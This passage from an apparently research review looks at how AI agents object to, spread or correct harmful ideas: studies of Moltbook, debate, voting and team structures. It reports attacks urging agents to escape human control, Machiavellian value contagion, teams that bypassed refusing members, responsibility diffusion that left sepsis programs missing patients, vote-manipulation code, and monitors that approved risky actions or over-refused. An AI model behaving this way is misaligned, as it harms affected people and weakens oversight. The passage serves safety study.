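Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for objections in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They gave each post an "Action-Inducing Risk Score", the share of its words that match a list of cues such as "run", "must" and "how to". They counted any post that scored above zero as an instruction, and 18.4% of posts met that threshold.

Manik and Wang used a second list of phrases, such as "unsafe", "risky" and "don't do this", to identify comments that warned against something. Most comments were neutral, and agreement was more common than warnings. But warnings made up a larger share of comments on posts with instructions than of comments on other posts. They show this difference only in a chart, so its exact size is unclear.

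Neither list measures danger. A post on how to back up files would count as an instruction, and a comment saying "this isn't risky" could count as a warning. The topic of a post could also explain part of the link, because posts about computer security are likely to contain instructions and to attract comments with the word "unsafe". The study had only one comment for every seven posts, while a later version of the same archive has about five for every two, so the earlier version may have missed many comments.

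Even a real warning doesn't show that any agent changed its behavior. Manik and Wang had no record of what agents did after reading a post. Agents on Moltbook rarely return to their discussions, so the agent that wrote a post may never see the warning. Other agents may act on the post without reading the comments.

Some agents do act on what they read on Moltbook. Zenity Labs, a security research group, used the site's ordinary features to get more than 1,000 agent installations to respond to a harmless request in under a week. Researchers could test whether warnings work by adding one to a random half of similar requests and comparing how many agents comply with and without it.

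### Attacks that attract attention

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, seem to have found the opposite of selective caution. They studied 27,269 agents over nine days and used text patterns to find attacks, which ranged from planted commands to appeals for agents to free themselves from human control. Attack posts had an average score of 309.3 votes, compared with 51.3 for other posts, which the paper describes as six times the engagement. Attack posts drew only about twice as many comments (8.0 versus 3.8).

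Four posts, each with between 586,000 and 731,000 votes, account for much of the difference in scores. The study detected 15,915 attacks in posts and comments. Even if all of these were posts, the four would have received more than half of the votes for attacks, and the average without them would be at most about 136.

The votes are also unreliable. The top post has about 27 times as many votes as there are agents in the dataset, and one agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system. Almost one agent in seven showed signs of coordination with other accounts, such as matching names or duplicate posts. Li also argues that people were behind most of the viral stories from Moltbook, including those about agents declaring hostility to humanity.

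The replies to attacks are more informative. Zhang, Mei and colleagues report that 7.5% of these replies warned against the attack or reported it, 4.9% went along with it, and 17.0% discussed it as philosophy. The average attack post received eight comments, so it drew about 0.6 warnings and 0.4 compliant replies. The researchers conclude that agents mistake dangerous material for an interesting topic. Some may, but an agent can discuss an idea without accepting it, and some of the philosophical replies may have argued against the post.

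The two Moltbook studies do not conflict, because Manik and Wang measured the share of comments that sound like warnings, while the sixfold figure is a comparison of votes. A post can attract both more warnings and more votes, and each warning also adds to the post's comment count. In both studies, only a small share of replies objected.

Strange beliefs also seem to have had less support on Moltbook than the publicity suggested. *Agents in the Wild* counts 50 communities about religion, but the most notable, which worshipped a lobster god, had 51 subscribers.

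### How harmful values spread

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, tested whether interacting with unethical agents changes the values a model expresses. In more than 3,500 games, three agents talked before each of five rounds and then chose whether to cooperate or pursue their own advantage. Before and after each game, one agent answered yes-or-no questions about its values, such as whether the end justifies the means. Its instructions described it only as a competitive player. In some games, the other two agents had the same instructions. In others, one was told to value cooperation and the other to win by any means, including lying.

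The table shows the change in how often the agent gave Machiavellian answers, in percentage points.

| Model | With two neutral players | With one kind and one malicious player |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 |

Harmful values therefore spread to two of the four models, where the kind player did not cancel out the malicious one. But the study had no games with one kind player and two neutral ones, so it can't show how much good a kind player does.

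Repeating the agent's original instructions, which told it that it was competitive, made the problem worse, raising Llama's increase to 45 points. When Chang and colleagues also reminded the agent of values it had endorsed before the game, Llama's increase was only 4 points. These are questionnaire results, though, and an agent that gives more Machiavellian answers might not behave any worse.

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five agents with fixed extreme views among 99 ordinary ones and had them discuss an election. On a seven-point scale, average opinion moved toward the extremists by 2.8 to 2.9 points in groups running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3.6-Plus, but by 0.9 in groups running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. No agent refused to take part, although some of the extremists had instructions to spread misinformation.

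It is unclear how much of this shift the extremists caused, because Chen and colleagues compared opinions before and after the discussion but did not run the same discussion without extremists. In a similar test about a financial crisis, opinions shifted almost as much with one extremist (2.80 points) as with ten (2.83). The discussion itself, or the alarming scenario, may therefore have caused most of the shift.

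The experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which an agent gains by betraying a partner that cooperates, did include a proper comparison. GPT-5.5 agents cooperated 95.4% of the time without extremists and 83.0% of the time with them. If the five extremists always betrayed their partners, the ordinary agents' own rate fell to about 87%, and some of that fall may be sensible retaliation.

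Researchers can also misjudge how far an idea has spread if they read only the agents' messages to each other. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while a few of them pushed a false answer. The other agents' private answers changed much more than their public statements. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that neutral agents adopted a biased minority's rhetoric more than its position. A transcript could therefore make a harmful idea look less or more widely accepted than it is.

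### Teams that work around an objector

A team can also produce a harmful plan without any malicious members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. Ten were consulting projects based on real US enforcement actions. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to increase its market presence and profits, a goal another lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. The other two were software projects, including a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

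A grading model scored the consulting proposals from 1 to 7 for how well they followed principles adapted from those Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, proposals from single agents scored 2.92 points higher than those from teams. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also found a gap.

Single agents refused more often than teams, but this explains only about 22% of the difference in their scores. On a project to increase the use of a social media service, for example, proposals from single agents that did not refuse scored 6.53, compared with 3.41 for teams. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the division of labour. They argue that agents working on a narrow part of a task overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task.

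Some team members refused to take part. The others then stopped emailing them and passed the work among themselves, so the agents that refused lost their influence over the result, and the final proposal was less likely to be a refusal.

The researchers designed these tasks to create a conflict between profit and ethics, and they don't claim every team or model behaves this way. Opus 4.1 is also an old model now.

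### Whether a group recovers

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) comes fairly close to a direct test of whether adding a few well-behaved agents can turn a group away from a harmful plan it has already adopted. The researchers had groups of 12 small Llama agents decide whether to send a security alert to a human or dismiss it, then replaced up to half of the agents with attackers that always voted to dismiss. When they removed the attackers or swapped them for honest agents, the average dismissal rate returned close to its earlier level, even after 30 rounds of pressure from the attackers.

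This result is more encouraging than De Marzo and colleagues' finding that a bad majority could outlast the agents that created it. But in the recovery tests, the researchers removed the attackers, which the group might not have managed by itself. The alerts in these tests were also borderline, so dismissing them was not clearly harmful.

### What makes an objection work

Agents seem to resist attacks better when they can see each other's reasons. In one of Magistrali and Shani's tests, a moderate attack raised the dismissal rate by 21 percentage points when honest agents saw only each other's decisions. When they could also read each other's reasons, the rate hardly changed, though stronger attacks sometimes still succeeded.

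A specific objection is also easier for others to check. In *The Troy Moment*, 42 teams of three agents shared a message board while working on the impossible programming tasks. Typically, one agent posted exactly where the test contradicted the task, and the others checked it before agreeing or changing course. The roughly 970 messages also included 22 reminders about what not to do.

Teams that mixed three models found the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three GPT-5.6 Sol agents. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Sol often found the problem first, while Fable tended to warn the others and report it to a human.

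Agents find an objection more persuasive when other agents support it, whether or not it is correct. Hu and Qu varied the number of peers that wrongly called a harmless item unsafe. The share of models that changed their answer rose by about 12 percentage points with one such peer and reached 96% with six.

An agent that objects may have more potential support than it can see. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in each group were instructed to oppose a policy privately but to fit in with the discussion, and 55% to 65% conformed. This shows how a group can appear to support a plan that most of its members oppose, but not how often agents would hide their doubts without those instructions.

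An objection should also be easier to accept before others have built on the plan. For example, the OpenAI agent that accepted a veto on emailing a dataset's owner had not yet written to anyone. In a consulting team, an agent that objects once a draft is circulating is asking its colleagues to throw away work.

Finally, the objection has to change what the group does. Suppose each agent in a team of five has an independent 50% chance of refusing a harmful project. If the others can work around anyone that refuses, the project stops only when all five refuse, which happens 3% of the time. If a single refusal can stop the project, it stops 97% of the time. But the same veto would also stop 41% of harmless projects if each agent had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to one.

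## Whether debate and peer review between agents remove errors

A veto or other objection depends on an agent deciding to speak up. Designers can instead require every agent to give criticism, by having agents debate their answers or review each other's work. This solves the problem seen on Moltbook, where agents rarely came back to read replies. But agents that do read criticism may still not change their minds in the right direction.

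### How a debate works

Du and colleagues introduced the usual debate procedure in 2023 to improve models' reasoning and factual accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the steps. Each agent first answers a question alone and gives its reasons. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasons, reconsiders its own, and gives an updated answer. After a fixed number of rounds, often two or three, the group chooses a final answer by majority vote or, in some versions, by consensus.

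A 2018 proposal for AI debate has AI systems argue in front of a judge. In the 2023 procedure, the debaters judge each other, so nobody outside the group decides which argument was better.

The final vote makes any test of debate harder to interpret. A vote among several independent answers is usually more accurate than one answer, so a debating team can beat a single agent even if the discussion doesn't improve the answers.

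### What discussion adds to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by also taking a vote on the agents' answers before any discussion. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and formal logic. The table shows average accuracy when each agent could read all the others' answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
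|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen's entire loss in the two-round debates came from the arithmetic test, where its vote was right 99% of the time without debate and 76% after two rounds. On the other six tests, voting alone and two rounds of debate were each right about 73% of the time. With arithmetic excluded, Llama was still more accurate with voting alone than with debate, by about 2.5 percentage points.

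Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which agents count each other's answers. An agent gives each possible answer *k* a weight *α*ₖ, and chooses that answer with probability

*α*ₖ / Σⱼ *α*ⱼ.

After reading a round of answers, it adds one to the weight of an answer for each agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. Each agent then has a 60% chance of being right. If four of the five answer correctly, every agent's weights become 7 and 3, and its chance of being right next time rises to 70%. If only one answers correctly, the weights become 4 and 6, and the chance falls to 40%. On average three agents answer correctly, which gives weights of 6 and 4, so the expected chance is still 60%.

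In general, if the agents that an agent listens to are on average as likely to be right as it is, then

E[*p*ₜ | round *t* − 1] = *p*ₜ₋₁,

where *p*ₜ is the agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale. Any one debate can move toward the truth or away from it, but the model predicts no improvement on average.

Discussion can still make a group more unanimous without making it more accurate, because all five agents now react to the same set of answers. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% after one round of discussion. The chance that all five agents give the wrong answer nearly doubles, from 1.0% to 1.9%.

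### What would break the result

The theorem assumes that agents choose from a fixed list of answers, count each answer equally, and ignore the reasons behind it. This is a severe assumption, because the point of a debate is to exchange reasons. The proof therefore shows only that agents gain nothing by repeatedly tallying one another's answers, and experiments are needed to show whether real agents do more than that. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the agents' average individual accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

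*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this theorem with one by Hu and colleagues (2025), who proved that discussion can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. In their model, one answer that fits the truth well makes the other agents more likely to be right in the next round. The two theorems differ in whether they assume agents can recognise a good answer.

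An outside check can identify right answers for the agents. Choi and colleagues tested a version of debate in which an agent that found the right answer kept it for the remaining rounds. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. The researchers had to supply the right answers, so the result is an upper limit and the method isn't usable in practice.

Other versions of debate used the majority answer as a stand-in for the truth. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. These versions raised accuracy to at most about 76%, so their main benefit was to keep debate from doing worse than a vote.

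The result would also fail if agents' revisions were biased toward correct answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs drift toward the truth if agents give more weight to confident answers and are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar drift from training that makes agents better critics. Both depend on agents having some sign of which answer is right, and confidence is no such sign if agents are equally confident when they are wrong.

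### How discussion spoils right answers

Wynn and colleagues ran debates among groups of three agents, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tests. Accuracy was lower after debate than in a vote taken beforehand in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on a test of general knowledge. Agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

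Scores for groups with only GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, changed by less than one point on each test. The largest losses were in groups that included Mistral, the weakest model. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about adding weak agents to a group than about debate among strong ones.

Telling the agents that they would score points only for correct answers didn't help, and in many cases they changed more right answers to wrong ones than before. They may have been unable to tell which argument was better, since this result suggests that a lack of incentive wasn't the problem.

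A wrong argument can persuade an agent to change its answer. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) looked at 487 cases in which an agent kept its answer after reflecting alone and after seeing its peers' answers, but changed it after reading their reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175. The study then tested GPT-4o on questions where it seemed easy to sway. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87.0% when it also read a wrong argument written for that question.

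By contrast, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which tested 23 small models, reports that corrections outnumbered harmful changes in every case. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

Part of the disagreement between studies may come from how accurate the agents were to begin with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple rule for this. Let *r* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and *s* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If *p* is the share of agents that are right, one round changes it by

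(1 − *p*)*r* − *ps*,

so discussion lowers accuracy whenever *p* > *r*/(*r* + *s*). With *r* = 30% and *s* = 10%, this threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66% after a round, while one that starts at 90% falls to 84%. The agents are equally good at revising in both groups, but the more accurate group has more right answers to lose.

The rule treats *r* and *s* as fixed, but in practice they depend on the model and on how many peers agree. It also doesn't by itself explain why some of Wynn and colleagues' least accurate groups lost the most. The agents in those groups must have been much worse at keeping a right answer than the agents in this example.

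Debate also produces more unanimous mistakes, as expected from the worked example. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra and Thukral (2026) compared debating agents with agents that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate was slightly more accurate than the initial vote, but it produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than private reflection did. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that five copies of Llama-3.1-8B all agreed on a wrong answer 16.4% of the time after a debate, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. A person who checks answers only when the agents disagree would miss many more errors after the debate.

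### When some agents start out misinformed

In the experiments above, the agents made the mistakes themselves. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an honest agent has read something false. Becker and colleagues had models write false passages about common-sense questions, factual questions and moral judgements, then gave such a passage to none, one, two or all three of the agents in a debate. No agent was instructed to deceive, and none knew that the passage might be false.

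A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Irrelevant passages usually made little difference, even when they were false. The debates used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so their results reflect unusually effective misinformation.

The June 2026 version of the study reported that debate reduced this damage compared with a single agent, and that majorities could often steer misinformed agents back to the right answer. In the revised version, the researchers compare each debate with a vote among three separate agents, with the same number having read the false passage as in the debate. Debate looks less effective in this comparison.

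When one of three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a vote without discussion, and on moral judgements it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models tested. The other two agents can outvote the misinformed one, but in a debate it sometimes persuades them. Becker and colleagues conclude that a debating group seems robust to one misinformed member mainly because the others outnumber it.

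Debate did much better when most of the agents were misinformed. With two or three misinformed agents, it beat the vote on all three tests for the models GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, by up to 24 points. Llama-3.3-70B showed such a gain only in some conditions and did worse than the vote on common-sense questions. The gains with three misinformed agents are the most striking, because every agent in those groups had been given the false passage. Discussion may have given the agents another chance to compare the passage with what they already knew.

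This is some of the best evidence that agents can correct a shared false belief by talking. Even with these gains, however, a debate among only misinformed agents was 16 to 45 points less accurate than one agent that had never seen the passage. The debates also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question, while the votes used 900 to 4,800. Some of the gain could come from the extra thinking rather than the exchange, and the study didn't test a single misinformed agent with the same token budget.

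A group with an informed majority could also reach the right answer by outvoting its misinformed agents without persuading them. In debates with five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Most of these agents would still hold their false belief if they went on to other work.

The false answer spread because misinformed agents disagreed with the others more often, which gave them more chances to change another agent's answer. They were not unusually persuasive. In a disagreement, an uninformed agent adopted a misinformed agent's answer no more often than another uninformed agent's. Speaking order also mattered. Other agents adopted the false answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last in each round, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

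True information may spread more easily than false information. On the common-sense test, telling one agent something true gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of telling all three, while misinforming one did 25% to 28% of the damage of misinforming all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, where one model showed no difference. True information also has an advantage if the other agents already lean toward the right answer.

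### Consensus and voting

Speaking order mattered especially under consensus, because Becker and colleagues took the last speaker's final answer as the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than consensus for all the models on moral judgements and for one model on common-sense questions. Most of the difference came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last and so decided the answer.

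With three misinformed agents, consensus was about as accurate as voting or up to 9 points more accurate. A majority vote keeps the error if most agents still hold it, but a last speaker that has read the whole discussion can side with a minority that had the better argument. When five agents debated common-sense questions, consensus was also at least as accurate as voting in nearly every condition, though for one model this was largely because the software could not read some of its votes.

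A group can therefore choose the better rule only if it knows how many of its members are misinformed, and it usually doesn't. A designer could at least rotate who speaks last, so that the same agent doesn't always decide.

Becker and colleagues also tested two simple safeguards. The first was a sentence warning agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents were misinformed, this warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When the information was true, it did not significantly lower accuracy under voting. The second safeguard was a reviewer that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on moral judgements for two models. The review may have come too late, because the agents had already stated their solutions.

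### Debate and one agent with the same budget

A team of five agents that debates for three rounds produces about fifteen answers, so comparing it with an agent that answers once is unfair. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the four tests. This advantage disappeared when debate was compared with a vote among nine answers from one model, which used about as much compute. On common-sense questions, the vote beat debate by 2.3 points. Debate did correct errors, but voting without discussion did at least as well.

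A single agent can also use the budget for one longer line of thought. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared this with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. With 100 thinking tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, debate was right 37.0% of the time on average and the single agent 29.0%. With 500, the single agent was slightly ahead, at 39.0% to 38.0%. Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with it, at all but the smallest budget.

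They explain this with a result from information theory. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything an agent has read, and *M* is a message written from *C*, then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. A single agent with all the material therefore has no less to go on than a team that passes summaries around. But it may use that material badly, especially if it is long or full of distractions, and then a team that divides it up could do better.

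Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies for the same problem. Teams had beaten an agent that answered once in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead vanished when the team was compared with several answers from one agent. Across all comparisons with repeated answers or a matched budget, teams were on average 4.2 points less accurate than a single agent. Most of the nine studies were written to question the value of teams, so this average may make teams look worse than they are.

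Debate can help more when the agents know different things. If they have all read the same material, no message can give them new evidence. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that such agents switched answers in only about 5% of turns, and suggests giving them different information or tools.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate among five agents with a hidden profile, a task in which the facts that all the agents could see favored the wrong one of four options. Debate found the right option 18.2% of the time. That was better than a vote among thirty separate answers, which used nearly as many tokens and was right 1.0% of the time, but worse than guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time.

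Debates did better, at 24.8%, when the researchers replaced every message with one about a different question. In the real debates, agents kept repeating the wrong answer. When an agent and its four peers all favored that answer, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time in a real debate and 63.0% of the time after reading irrelevant messages. These agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small and old model. Claude Mythos 5's success with Anthropic's hidden profiles suggests that newer models can make much better use of what their peers know.

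### How errors grow in different team structures

Most debates concern one question with a short answer. In longer tasks, an early mistake can affect everything that follows, and the team's structure determines who has a chance to catch it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared five team structures on six kinds of task, including financial analysis, programming and web research. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and tried to keep the computing budgets equal.

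| Structure | Tasks completed | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, results merged without checking | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Peers that debate | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator that checks the others' work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator, with some direct contact between peers | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It does not mean that separate agents made seventeen times as many errors. They failed 63.0% of their tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

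The poor result for separate agents isn't evidence against voting either, because their outputs went into one document without a vote or any comparison that could have removed mistakes.

Teams with a coordinator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and coordinators were especially good at catching omissions. But these teams completed about as many tasks as single agents did, probably because the effort they spent on messages roughly offset the benefit of the corrections.

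The results also varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents can study a company's revenue and costs separately, a coordinated team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a coordinated team lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds for newer models, debate will help them less on the tasks they already do well.

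Dividing up the work also removes the protection of a vote. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents with different subtasks do not duplicate each other's work, so no majority can outvote a mistake. If a project needs five parts and each has a 90% chance of being right, all five are right only 59% of the time.

### Tasks with a cheap test

Outside checks, such as a program's tests or a proof checker, can stop a persuasive but wrong argument from replacing a right answer. In the earlier example with *r* = 30% and *s* = 10%, a group that was 90% accurate lost six percentage points in a round of discussion. If agents can change an answer only when the new one passes a test, and the test accepts 95% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones, the group's accuracy instead rises to about 92%. The test can be fairly crude, since accuracy would still rise slightly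 if it accepted 30% of the bad changes.

A fair comparison would give the same test to agents that work alone. If one attempt at a program succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 97% of the time, and a reliable test will identify it. Discussion helps only if it produces solutions that separate attempts would miss, or produces the same solutions with less effort.

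Many questions have no such test. Whether a contract is fair or a plan would harm someone depends on judgement, and a reviewer from the same model may share the mistake. On moral judgements, every model that Becker and colleagues tested did worse in a debate with one misinformed agent than in a vote. The lack of a test matters especially for harmful beliefs, because agents usually can't run a program to show that a plan is wrong.

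### Peer review in a search for software flaws

Looking for software flaws is closer to the first kind of task, because an agent can often demonstrate a flaw by triggering it. In Anthropic's search of 15 open-source projects, the 45 agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter decided whether each flaw was real and new.

The agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, so working together changed how they searched. But the total of 266 accepted flaws doesn't show how many errors the reviewers removed. Suppose the agents had first reported 400 flaws, of which 134 were false. The reviewers could have caught all 134, or approved all 400 and left the arbiter to reject the false ones. The final count would be 266 either way. To measure the reviewers' contribution, Anthropic would need to count the false reports before and after peer review,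 and the real flaws that reviewers rejected.

The agents also had little need to correct each other's beliefs because, as Anthropic notes, they did not rely directly on one another's work. An agent that missed a flaw therefore did not mislead the rest. The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. An arbiter can reject a false report, but it has no report to examine when every agent overlooks a flaw.

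## Rules and institutions that could make agents correct each other

When several agents each build one part of a program, testing the finished program may be nobody's job. Peer review doesn't solve this if reviewers look only at the parts they receive. A designer can change how the group works, for example by deciding who has to check the whole program and what information agents must pass on with a claim.

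### Making one agent responsible

*Aligning AI Teams* tests several such changes, mainly on two software tasks that Shen and colleagues had used. In one, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents are supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14.

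The standard team had a manager and eight coders that could not message each other. For all five Claude models, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs that one agent wrote alone. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. The other task was to recommend news articles that attract readers but are not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. So a developer can't tell from one task how a team will behave on another.

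The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the standard team's safety score, averaged over the models. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
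| Specification and safety lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could edit any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. Only the lead and the specification together reliably brought the sepsis teams up to the level of single agents. The lead alone barely helped on the news task, and the specification alone helped inconsistently on both tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder on the sepsis task that it was personally responsible for safety did not bring the teams up to the level of single agents either.

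These results fit diffusion of responsibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it miss patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents agreed a problem needed fixing but said another agent should do it. Others argued that it didn't need fixing, or said nothing. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24.1 points to 3.9.

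That 84% reduction is a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign the team structures but not the behaviors. On the news task, the same behaviors explained only 16% of the gap, a statistically insignificant share. The standard teams found harm in only about 7% of their news runs, so they rarely had a problem to pass to someone else.

A safety lead mainly helps agents notice errors, and its power to edit files also helps them revise. The specification did not make the sepsis teams test more or discover more. It seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, which is useful but different from correcting a mistake. A program that treats every patient for sepsis would miss no cases, so it would get a perfect safety score without using any information about the disease.

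The researchers also tried an independent ethics lead in teams that wrote consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on that task, these teams' proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. Authority alone may not be enough, though. The results hardly changed when Anthropic made one agent the CEO of a group building a computer game, or told the group which kinds of team to form. The safety lead, by contrast, had a particular result to check and the power to fix it.

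All the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* ran on Claude models and were told which harm to avoid. A lead could still miss a false belief that it shared with the rest of its team.

### Passing on how a claim was tested

An agent that passes on a claim may drop its caveats, as the founder of the OpenAI agents' message board did in July. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports that ordinary summaries often lose caveats. In one test, an agent proposed an action, another summarised the proposal, and a monitor later decided whether to approve it. The summaries kept the claim that somebody had authorised the action but dropped the note that nobody had verified this. Monitors that had paid attention to the note when it was present approved a larger number of risky actions when it was missing.

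Telling the monitors to distrust unverified claims worked for some models. Others refused too often or continued to approve risky actions. The study therefore recommends storing a claim's test status as separate data that stays attached to the claim, so that the status doesn't depend on how an agent words its summary.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the effect of attaching such a record. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed each through a chain of five agents running on the same small open model. At the end of the chain, 62.7% of the claims still had the same meaning when the agents received only text, compared with 97.0% when each claim came with its support status, source, evidence and history. The share of unsupported additions in the final text fell from 31% to 2%.

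The record keeps a guess from becoming more detailed, but it doesn't test the guess. None of these agents could check whether a claim was true, although their instructions asked for a "verified summary". The agents also left the record incomplete or wrong in 6% to 16% of outputs at each stage. If those failures were independent, only about 60% of claims would get through all five stages with every record intact. It would be safer for software to carry the record than for agents to copy it.

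A claim's source and test status matter more than its author's identity because even an honest author can be wrong. In an example from *PCM* (2026), one agent asks another to refund $120. The first agent says that Alice approved refunds of up to $200, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the right website. A signature proves which agent sent the request, but that agent may have mistaken a failed test for a successful one. *PCM* also notes that an agent can sign a lie with its own key.

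*PCM* borrows an idea from proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that the receiving computer can check. For the refund, useful evidence would be the test output and an approval signed by Alice. The approval still depends on Alice's identity, though not on the sender's.

A shared memory also has to detect when several claims come from one source. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tests this with groups of articles that look alike. In some groups, all the articles cite a single document, and in others they cite independent documents that make the same point. A memory system that only counts supporting articles would treat both kinds of group the same way.

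### Recording changes of belief

In their proposal for auditable belief updates, Li and colleagues go further and ask what an agent should log when it changes its mind. They represent a belief as

*b* = (*v*, *u*, *e*, *s*, *r*),

where *v* is how strongly the agent holds it, *u* is how uncertain the agent is, *e* is a trail leading back to the evidence, *s* is the reliability of the source, and *r* is how easily somebody could manipulate the belief. When new information arrives, a language model proposes a change to these values. A check that they call a Cognitive Firewall then blocks the change if it is large, has little evidence behind it, and seems to exploit a weak spot such as flattery or fear.

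The proposal also limits the influence of the group. An agent's next belief is

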